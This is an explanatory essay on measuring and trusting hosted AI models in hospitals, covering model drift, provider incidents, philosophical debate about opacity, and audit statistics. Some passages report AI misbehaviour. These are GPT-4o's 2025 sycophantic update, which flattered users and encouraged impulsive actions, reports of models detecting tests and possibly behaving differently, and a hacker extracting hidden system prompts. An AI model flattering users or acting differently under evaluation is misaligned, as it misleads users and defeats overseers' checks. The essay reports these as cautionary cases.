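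Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the revised study, published in October 2023:

| Numbers tested | March version correct | June version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Accuracy now fell from 84% to 51%, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The March version did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because many were easier. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which can be recognised by their last digit because they are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. The March version could therefore recognise easy composites, but there is little evidence that it could reliably recognise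 hard ones.

Most of the March version's advantage also depended on writing out its working. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version did not follow the instruction and its answers averaged four characters, the length of "[No]". Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

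Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behaviour). They explain that a model gains most of its capabilities in the first stage of training, and that later, cheaper training can bring out a capability or suppress it. A model that stops showing its working may still do so if someone words the request differently.

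The study's programming test is a clearer example. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the testing software could not read. After removing the extra text, Chen and colleagues found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70% between versions. The model had become better at programming, although it was worse at following the instruction to return only code.

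A deployer needs to know whether a model has changed its behaviour or lost an ability, because the remedies differ. A new prompt or a small program that strips out formatting may restore a useful behaviour, but neither can restore a lost ability. Until someone finds the remedy, both problems can cause the same harm. If a hospital's software expects a list of medicines under a certain heading and the model starts using a different one, the list might vanish from the summary even though the model wrote it correctly.

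The study does not show that GPT-4 was getting worse in general. Its accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a difference of about 15 questions out of 340, some of which could be chance. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number test from 49.6% to 76.2%. Simon Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, thought the missing release notes might be the more important issue. He wrote that developers could hardly build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months. OpenAI offered dated versions, but at the time it kept them available for only a few months.

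### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. To train an update, the company has the model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

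The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company relied on the test results and the users' responses, and launched the update.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users who asked the same question on Friday, Monday morning and Wednesday could have received answers from three different combinations of model and prompt, all called GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden prompts from before and after the rollback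 and found differences. OpenAI's account confirms the prompt change, but not that the extracted texts were genuine.

The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. After the rollback, it promised to announce even subtle changes, explain their known limitations and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release.

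Sycophancy matters for accuracy because the user can be wrong. A doctor might prefer a draft that repeats their mistaken diagnosis to one that includes a conflicting scan result. If the hospital judged the model only by doctors' ratings, the model's error rate could rise while its ratings improved.

### Three faults at once: Claude in August and September 2025

A service can get worse even if nobody changes the model. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* notes that Anthropic had said it does not change a released model's parameters without changing the version number. But in August 2025, faults in the software that runs its models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped for several days.

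On 5 August, some ordinary requests to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that the company was preparing for texts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first.

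On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The fault occasionally made the models assign a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

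The third fault involved rounding. In late 2024 Anthropic had discovered that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a temporary workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the chips used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

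Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Users began complaining in early August, but the early complaints looked much like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open its investigation until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a final score can look normal even if some steps went wrong. The results also varied too much from run to run to reveal small changes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine, especially if users had not reported them. Because the faults affected different models and machines at different times, the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously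 on the systems that serve customers.

Quality also depended on how a customer accessed the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the two other faults affected neither service. Two hospitals using the same named model in the same week could have received noticeably different quality.

The hypothetical hospital would probably have missed the routing fault. Suppose misrouting doubled the rate of serious errors in the drafts it affected, from 2% to 4%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would rise to 2.016%, or about two extra flawed drafts a month. Even if 16% of requests had been misrouted all month, as they were in the worst hour, the overall rate would have reached only 2.32%. The weekly audit of 100 drafts would then find an average of 2.3 serious errors instead of 2, a difference far too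 small to notice in a few weeks.

### Three product changes: Claude Code in March and April 2026

Users complained about Claude again in early 2026, and this time the causes were in the application. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code. The changes also affected two related products, but not customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

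On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. Users had complained that the tool sometimes took so long that it appeared to freeze. In the company's tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse answers much faster. Anthropic told users about the change. Many found the tool less intelligent, but most left the setting at its new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

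A change on 26 March was supposed to save money by deleting the model's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, the application deleted older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had made earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

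On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make its models less wordy. The line set limits of 25 words for text between actions and 100 words for final answers unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed that this line lowered performance by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

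Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed the deletion error. It occurred only in sessions idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change to how the tool displayed reasoning, hid the error in most sessions. Anthropic's staff also often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public build, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt.

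Statistical tests that detect hidden changes by repeatedly sending the same prompts to an endpoint would have missed these problems if run through the API. Similarly, if the vendor of the hospital's drafting tool limited summaries to 100 words, the model could still pass every test at the provider's endpoint while the drafts lost instructions about blood-thinning drugs. To catch this, the hospital would have to run test records through the whole application, including long and complicated cases that a short summary cannot safely cover.

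## Whether measured reliability can stand in for understanding

A hospital can count how many of a hosted model's drafts contain serious errors, even though it cannot find out why the model wrote a particular sentence. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a count is a good enough reason to rely on the model. Holm (2023) names two positions and defends the first, the Explanation View, which holds that clinicians may use an opaque system's output only if they can get an explanation of why the system produced it. On the second, the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability.

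### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin asks for more than explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can understand directly. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that shows how it reaches its answer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

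1. In high-stakes decisions, people need to know what a model computed, so that they can find its mistakes and allow for facts it did not receive.
2. An explanation added afterwards cannot match an opaque model in every case. If it did, it could replace the model.
3. Users cannot tell in which cases the explanation is wrong, so it does not give them the knowledge they need.
4. For many high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model can be just as accurate.
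5. Developers should therefore use interpretable models for these decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting reoffending that uses more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules has similar error rates. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

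A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A judge who could read the model's rules would also see what they leave out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that used race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a program that never used race could produce much the same pattern.

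*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves and make better decisions with it. The evidence is mixed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites studies in which explanations made users overconfident or led to worse results than the opaque system alone. A hospital that adds explanations to its drafts would have to test whether they help its own doctors.

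### How far the case extends to free text

Rudin's claim about equal accuracy applies mainly to structured data, such as a table with columns for age and prior arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Some of that data was free text from repair tickets, but the output was a prediction about equipment. When a language model writes a discharge summary, its output must also be free text.

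No short list of rules can turn notes by a dozen clinicians into a coherent account of a hospital stay, and no interpretable system does this nearly as well as a large language model, so the premise of equal accuracy does not hold here. Rudin's proposed law would ban an opaque model only if an interpretable one performed equally well, so it would allow the hospital's model. Rudin had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, but accepted that one might exist.

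Someone could still argue that if only an opaque model can do a critical task, no model should do it. A draft European rule on manufacturing would bar language models from critical uses. But such a ban needs a different justification, namely that the possible harm outweighs what people would lose without the model.

Rudin also makes a weaker proposal, that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are. This is useful for text if the deployer divides up the task. A conventional program can use rules that anyone can check to copy the patient's medicines and laboratory results from the record, including the blood results that the Dutch hospital's tool could miss. The language model would then write only the narrative.

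### The comparison with medicines

Doctors have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades without knowing exactly how it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this feature of medicine to defend opaque AI. Medical knowledge itself is often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", in London's words, which Ratti and Zuchowski quote in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* London's argument can be set out like this:

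1. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why.
2. Good trials justify its use anyway, and are often a better guide than theories about how the body works.
3. An opaque AI system is in a similar position to such a treatment.
4. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand can harm patients.
5. Hospitals should therefore judge an AI system by its tested accuracy at a specific task, compared with the alternatives.

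The history of breast surgery supports the second premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

Trials can test AI in the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a Swedish trial of breast screening whose early results covered about 80,000 women. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common in the AI group. These women benefited whether or not anyone could explain the system's ratings.

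Critics of explainability have called the preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. An accurate system helps nobody if clinicians ignore it. This is a good reason to test clinicians and the system together, as the Swedish trial did, but it does not show that clinicians' preferences are wise.

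Ratti and Zuchowski draw ideas from the comparison with medicines, but they don't think trial methods carry over unchanged. Besides testing the molecule, a drug trial helps to establish the dose, the timing, which patients benefit and which should avoid the drug. The drug becomes less dependable as doctors move away from those conditions. An AI system needs a similar account of its intended users, its software and hardware, the data it receives and the tasks it can do, and an accuracy figure is incomplete without one.

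A provider can also replace a language model overnight with a different one and keep the name, which a company that sells lithium cannot do with its compound.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is a theory of justified belief whose leading version comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. As *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, a belief's justification depends on whether the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not understand the process. People can be justified in believing what they see, for example, without knowing how the retina works. The paper defends the opposing view, that a belief is justified only if the person has access to the reasons for it.

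Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. The view is, in essence, that a person is justified in believing a result if they believe it because a reliable simulation produced it. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results hold up when assumptions vary, a history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert knowledge.

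Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and stresses that a reliable system is one that would usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not just one that has scored well in the past. Durán discusses a network that two researchers trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. They reported about 95% accuracy, but Durán considers the network unreliable because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that a face cannot reveal. Evidence of reliability must therefore also cover how well a system fits established knowledge and whether it survives scrutiny by other experts.

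A hospital could make a similar mistake by scoring drafts on how closely they resembled doctors' old summaries, because a model that left out what the doctors usually left out would score well.

Durán's theory requires evidence that a deployer of a hosted model often cannot get, such as how the developers collected the data and chose the settings. The deployer then has to rely much more on its own measurements of the outputs, which apply only to the system it measured.

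### When a track record lapses

A record of correct drafts supports trust in the next draft only if the same process produces that draft under similar conditions. Suppose the hypothetical hospital has reviewed 2,600 drafts, 100 a week for 26 weeks. If the provider replaced the model at the start of the last week, only 100 of those drafts came from the current model. A new version often resembles the old one, but nobody at the hospital knows how closely, so the other 2,500 are weak evidence. If the provider did not announce the change, the hospital may keep citing all 2,600.

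Change over time is the hardest problem for anyone who wants reliability to replace understanding. Durán accepts that claims of reliability do not last forever and that a system becomes unreliable if its failures persist, but someone has to look for those failures. A deployer that cannot inspect the model must keep checking whether the system or its conditions have changed, and keep measuring how often the outputs are right. It needs both because an unchanged model can make more errors when the patients change, and a small audit may take a long time to reveal the effects of a new model. By the reliabilists' own standard, a single validation before launch is not enough for a service that can change.

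It can also be hard to say what counts as the same process, which philosophers call the generality problem. A single draft can be classed as the output of a named model, of a particular application, or of that application used on complicated heart cases, and each may have a different error rate. For example, the hypothetical hospital's overall rate of 2% would mislead a doctor whose patient had a complicated stay, for which the rate was 6%. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) warns that calling a system reliable at "medical questions" encourages people to apply its track record to different tasks. A system that is good at retrieving facts from records might be poor at calculating a dose.

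IBM's Watson for Oncology shows that a system's reputation in one country can be a poor guide to its performance in another. According to Durán, it succeeded in the US market, although reports suggest many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

Hatherley coins the term "update opacity" for cases in which experts cannot explain why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make those lessons wrong even if it makes the model more accurate. Studies have found that the joint performance of people and AI can fall sharply after an update and recover only as users adjust.

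One measure of this risk is the compatibility score: of the cases the old version got right, the share that the new version also gets right. Suppose an update halves the hospital's flawed drafts from 200 to 100 a month, but 60 of the 100 are drafts that the old version would have got right. The compatibility score is high, at 9,740 ÷ 9,800, or 99.4%, even though most of the remaining errors are in places where doctors have learned not to look.

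Human experts change their minds too, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley answers that a colleague can explain a change of advice when asked, and that one expert affects far fewer decisions than a widely used system.

### What reasons add to an error rate

An error rate describes a group of cases, but a person affected by a decision wants to challenge that particular decision. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) gives the example of a welfare agency whose software rejects applicants without explanation. Telling applicants that the software is right 98% of the time would not help those it wrongly rejects. The agency then starts to give specific reasons, cite the relevant rules and offer an appeal. An applicant can now point out that the agency has the wrong income on file, even though the software is still complex.

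Reasons also help people find faults that accuracy tests miss. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. Such a network could score well at one hospital and fail at another with different machines. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have exposed the problem.

Most importantly for monitoring, knowing a model's reasons can help people predict its failures. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a hypothetical model that recognises COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, some of these symptoms become less common. Someone who knows which symptoms the model uses can predict that it will start to miss cases, rather than finding out from its error rate after it has missed them.

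*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even when a model matches a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, the phenomenon may work differently from the model. A faithful explanation of why a model predicted heart failure therefore does not by itself explain what is wrong with the patient's heart.

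The missing reasons also matter less when the user can check the output in another way. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots from others. The network was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance. This suggested that the properties were connected, and the mathematicians used that clue to form a conjecture. Any resulting theorem depends on its proof, so the network's opacity does not weaken it.

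A doctor who checks the phrase "severe aortic stenosis" in a model's discharge draft against the scan report does not need the model's reasons, because the report shows whether the diagnosis is correct. If the doctor signs the draft without checking it, they are relying on the model's record of accuracy. The tool would save doctors much less time if they checked every statement this way.

### Governing opacity instead of removing it

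Herrera and Calderón argue that institutions should manage opacity they cannot remove. They would first reduce avoidable opacity, such as poor documentation, then limit the use of systems that remain opaque, and finally rely on institutions to oversee those systems. In their example, a hospital uses an AI system to read chest X-rays but does not let it work alone. The hospital documents every diagnosis, and patients can consult a human expert.

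Oversight is a practical answer to a problem that inspection cannot yet solve, but it is only as good as the evidence behind it. A review board that sees the results of only one test before launch has no better grounds for trust than the doctors it reassures. Providers could also reduce opacity by saying when they change a model, so on this approach institutions should press for disclosure before they ask anyone to trust the model.

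Schmidt and Blatt (2026) partly reconcile the two sides in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They argue that any assessment of reliability must consider the people who use the system and the ethical stakes. For the assessment to guide action, those people also need reasons they can access, which usually requires an institution to divide up the work. For example, a doctor who signs a summary cannot review 100 other drafts that week, but the hospital's audit team can tell the doctor the current error rate for that kind of patient, the most common mistakes and the date of the last known change. This information gives the doctor reasons to rely on the model or to check it more closely, even though it does not explain how the model works.

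The same error rate can justify relying on a model in one setting but not in another. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that trusting an output means deciding to act on it, a decision that depends on the risks as well as the evidence. A 2% rate of serious errors might be tolerable in drafts that doctors check carefully but unacceptable in summaries that go straight to patients.

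Much then depends on the people doing the checking. Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about military systems, argue that people with good judgment and enough knowledge of an opaque system can use it responsibly. They also warn that a person assigned to supervise a system may be unable to intervene effectively. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* distinguishes a system's reliability from the capacity to correct its errors, which must be measured separately. The hospital can audit its doctors' edits as well as the model's drafts, counting how many serious errors the doctors remove and how many correct statements they change by mistake.

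## Estimating how often a model is wrong in actual use

A track record is a good reason to rely on a model only if somebody has measured it properly. Test scores are the easiest measurements to find, but they measure how a model did on the test's cases under the test's rules. A hospital has different patients and records, and its users may misread the model's output.

### Simulated cases and real users

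In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department admission records into interactive exercises (ICT&health, *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis*, 2026). MAI-DxO and a group of generalist doctors began each case with limited information and could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis.

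| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency records | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The 36.1% is the score for doctors who could look things up. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors without textbooks or online references scored 22% on the journal cases, so the rule on references made a difference of about 14 points. The study compared the system with individual doctors, not with teams of specialists.

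*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which a language model called the gatekeeper had the whole case file and revealed a finding only when the doctor or the AI system asked for it. If either ordered a test that the file did not mention, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

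This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to work out what it needs to know. But the gatekeeper answered in clinical language from a complete file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. The journal also selects cases for their teaching value, so they are not a typical mix of patients, though the emergency records are closer to one. Nobody treated the simulated patients, so the study could not measure whether the system's diagnoses would have improved anyone's health.

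*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with members of the public, gave a much less encouraging result. The trial recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. The trial randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

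Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with participants | Chose the right action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
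| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers were worse still. In every group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark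 room.

Tests without real users would not have predicted these failures. On exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the participants did, and their scores across the ten scenarios showed no relationship to the participants' scores.

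The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three of its chatbots, so its percentages are a poor guide to what happens when someone consults a chatbot today. The participants were also only imagining an illness. But the trial compared the same models with and without real users, and a better model would not necessarily close the gap between those results. MAI-DxO might close part of it, because it chooses its own questions instead of relying on patients to know which symptoms matter. Microsoft plans to test this in a study at a Boston hospital, where patients will talk to the system and doctors will assess them independently.

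Neither study gives the hypothetical hospital an error rate for its discharge summaries. Rao and colleagues also caution that some models have detected that they were being tested and may behave differently in real use. The hospital can avoid these problems by reviewing drafts that the model has already written for real patients.

### Drawing and reviewing an audit sample

Before anyone reviews a draft, the hospital has to write down what it will count. Its definition of a serious error needs worked examples, such as a missing instruction to stop a blood-thinning drug. Without them, reviewers will gradually change what they count, and the measured error rate will change even if the model's performance does not. The hospital counts drafts that contain at least one serious error, so a draft with three serious errors counts once.

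The software must save each draft as the model wrote it, because doctors will edit it. Reviewers also need the full patient record, not just the notes that the application passed to the model.

A simple way to draw the sample is to have a program give every draft written that week a random number and pick the 100 with the lowest numbers, so that every draft has the same chance of selection. Doctors' complaints are valuable for finding faults, but they can't replace a random sample, because doctors easily overlook omissions and may stop reporting problems when they are busy.

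A hospital can often learn more from the same number of reviews by dividing the drafts into groups before drawing, which is called stratified sampling. Suppose again that 80% of stays are routine, with serious errors in 1% of drafts, and 20% are complicated, with serious errors in 6%. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 80 complicated stays. The hospital could choose to review 200 of each kind instead, and would expect to find 2 flawed drafts among the routine stays and 12 among the complicated ones. It would be wrong to divide 14 by 400 and report 3.5%, because complicated stays make up half of this sample but only a fifth of the hospital's work. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to its real share:

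$$0.8 \times \frac{2}{200} + 0.2 \times \frac{12}{200} = 2\%$$

The table compares the two ways of dividing 400 reviews. The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate.

| Drafts reviewed | Standard error for all drafts | Standard error for complicated stays |
|---|---|---|
| 320 routine, 80 complicated | 0.69 points | 2.7 points |
| 200 routine, 200 complicated | 0.66 points | 1.7 points |

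The overall estimate barely improves, but the hospital learns much more about the patients for whom errors are most common. To do this, it has to classify stays before the review, for example by length or by the number of departments involved.

Reviewers should not know anything that could sway them. The hospital could mix some summaries written by doctors with the model's, without saying which are which, as in the San Francisco comparison. This would also give the hospital a human error rate to compare with the model's. A second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict.

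Two reviewers will still sometimes disagree. The doctors who prepared the scenarios for Bean and colleagues could rewrite a scenario until everyone agreed on the answer. A hospital cannot do this with its patients' records, so it needs a rule for settling disagreements, such as referring them to a senior clinician, and should report how often they occurred. If reviewers disagreed about 5% of drafts, an error rate of 2% would depend heavily on how the senior clinician settled those cases.

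Reviewers' mistakes can bias the estimated error rate. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of seriously flawed drafts and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. With a true error rate of 2%, the reviewer would flag 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.6% of drafts. The wrongly flagged drafts outnumber the missed ones because there are 49 times as many sound drafts as flawed ones. To limit the work of double review, a second clinician could check every draft the first flagged and a random share of those the first passed.

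### What 400 reviews can establish

In four weeks the hypothetical hospital reviews 400 drafts and finds serious errors in 8 of them, which is 2%. Another 400 drafts from the same month might have contained 5 or 12, so the hospital should report a range as well. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for a proportion. If *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of reviews and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

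$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 8 errors in 400 drafts, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.0% to 3.9%. So about 100 to 390 of the hospital's 10,000 drafts a month could contain serious errors. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

The interval extends further above 2% than below it, which is reasonable for a rate that cannot fall below zero. The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.6% to 3.4%. It works badly when errors are rare. If reviewers find none, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though the true error rate could be higher.

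More reviews narrow the interval, but slowly. The hospital has to review about four times as many drafts to halve its width:

| Drafts reviewed | Serious errors found | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (one week) | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 400 (four weeks) | 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| 1,600 (sixteen weeks) | 32 | 1.4% to 2.8% |

A single week's audit cannot distinguish an excellent model from a rather bad one. Sixteen weeks of audits give a useful estimate of the error rate, but only if the model and its tasks stayed the same throughout.

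The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. For MAI-DxO's 83.2% on 304 journal cases, the same formula gives about 79% to 87%, since another 304 cases of the same kind might have been easier or harder. The difference between a gatekeeper and a patient could change accuracy by much more, and the interval does not account for it.

Sometimes reviewers find no serious errors at all. The rule of three then gives a quick upper limit. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

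$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no serious errors in a week's sample of 100 drafts, the hospital can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 3%. Even if the true rate were 2%, about 13% of weekly samples would contain no serious errors. To show that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, reviewers would have to check 3,000 drafts without finding one, which would take 30 weeks.

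The rule is also useful for checking other people's results. The evaluation of the Dutch discharge tool found no hallucinations in 292 summaries. Even if it missed none, the true rate could have been as high as 3/292, or about 1%. At that rate, a hospital producing 10,000 drafts a month would have hallucinations in about 100 of them.

### Automated graders and their biases

The hospital's clinicians have time to review only about 100 drafts a week, but an automated grader, usually another language model, could judge every draft. The grader receives the patient's notes, the draft and written criteria, and either flags the draft as seriously wrong or passes it.

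Microsoft's researchers used a grader because their system and the doctors gave diagnoses in free text, and two correct answers might be worded differently. In the version Nori and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 compared each diagnosis with the published one and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct because the patient's treatment would have been largely the same.

Physicians then graded 56 of the AI system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors' for themselves. They disagreed with the grader on only five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. The researchers reported the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If *a* is the observed share of agreement and *c* is the share expected by chance,

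$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader's kappa was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. This is strong agreement, but the task was fairly easy because the grader only had to compare a short diagnosis with a known correct answer. A grader of discharge summaries has to compare a whole draft with a patient's notes to find one wrong or missing statement.

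A simpler program is enough for some tasks. Bean and colleagues checked participants' lists of conditions with software that accepted a match if no more than 20% of the characters differed. The software wrongly rejected two and wrongly accepted two of the 200 answers that the researchers had scored by hand.

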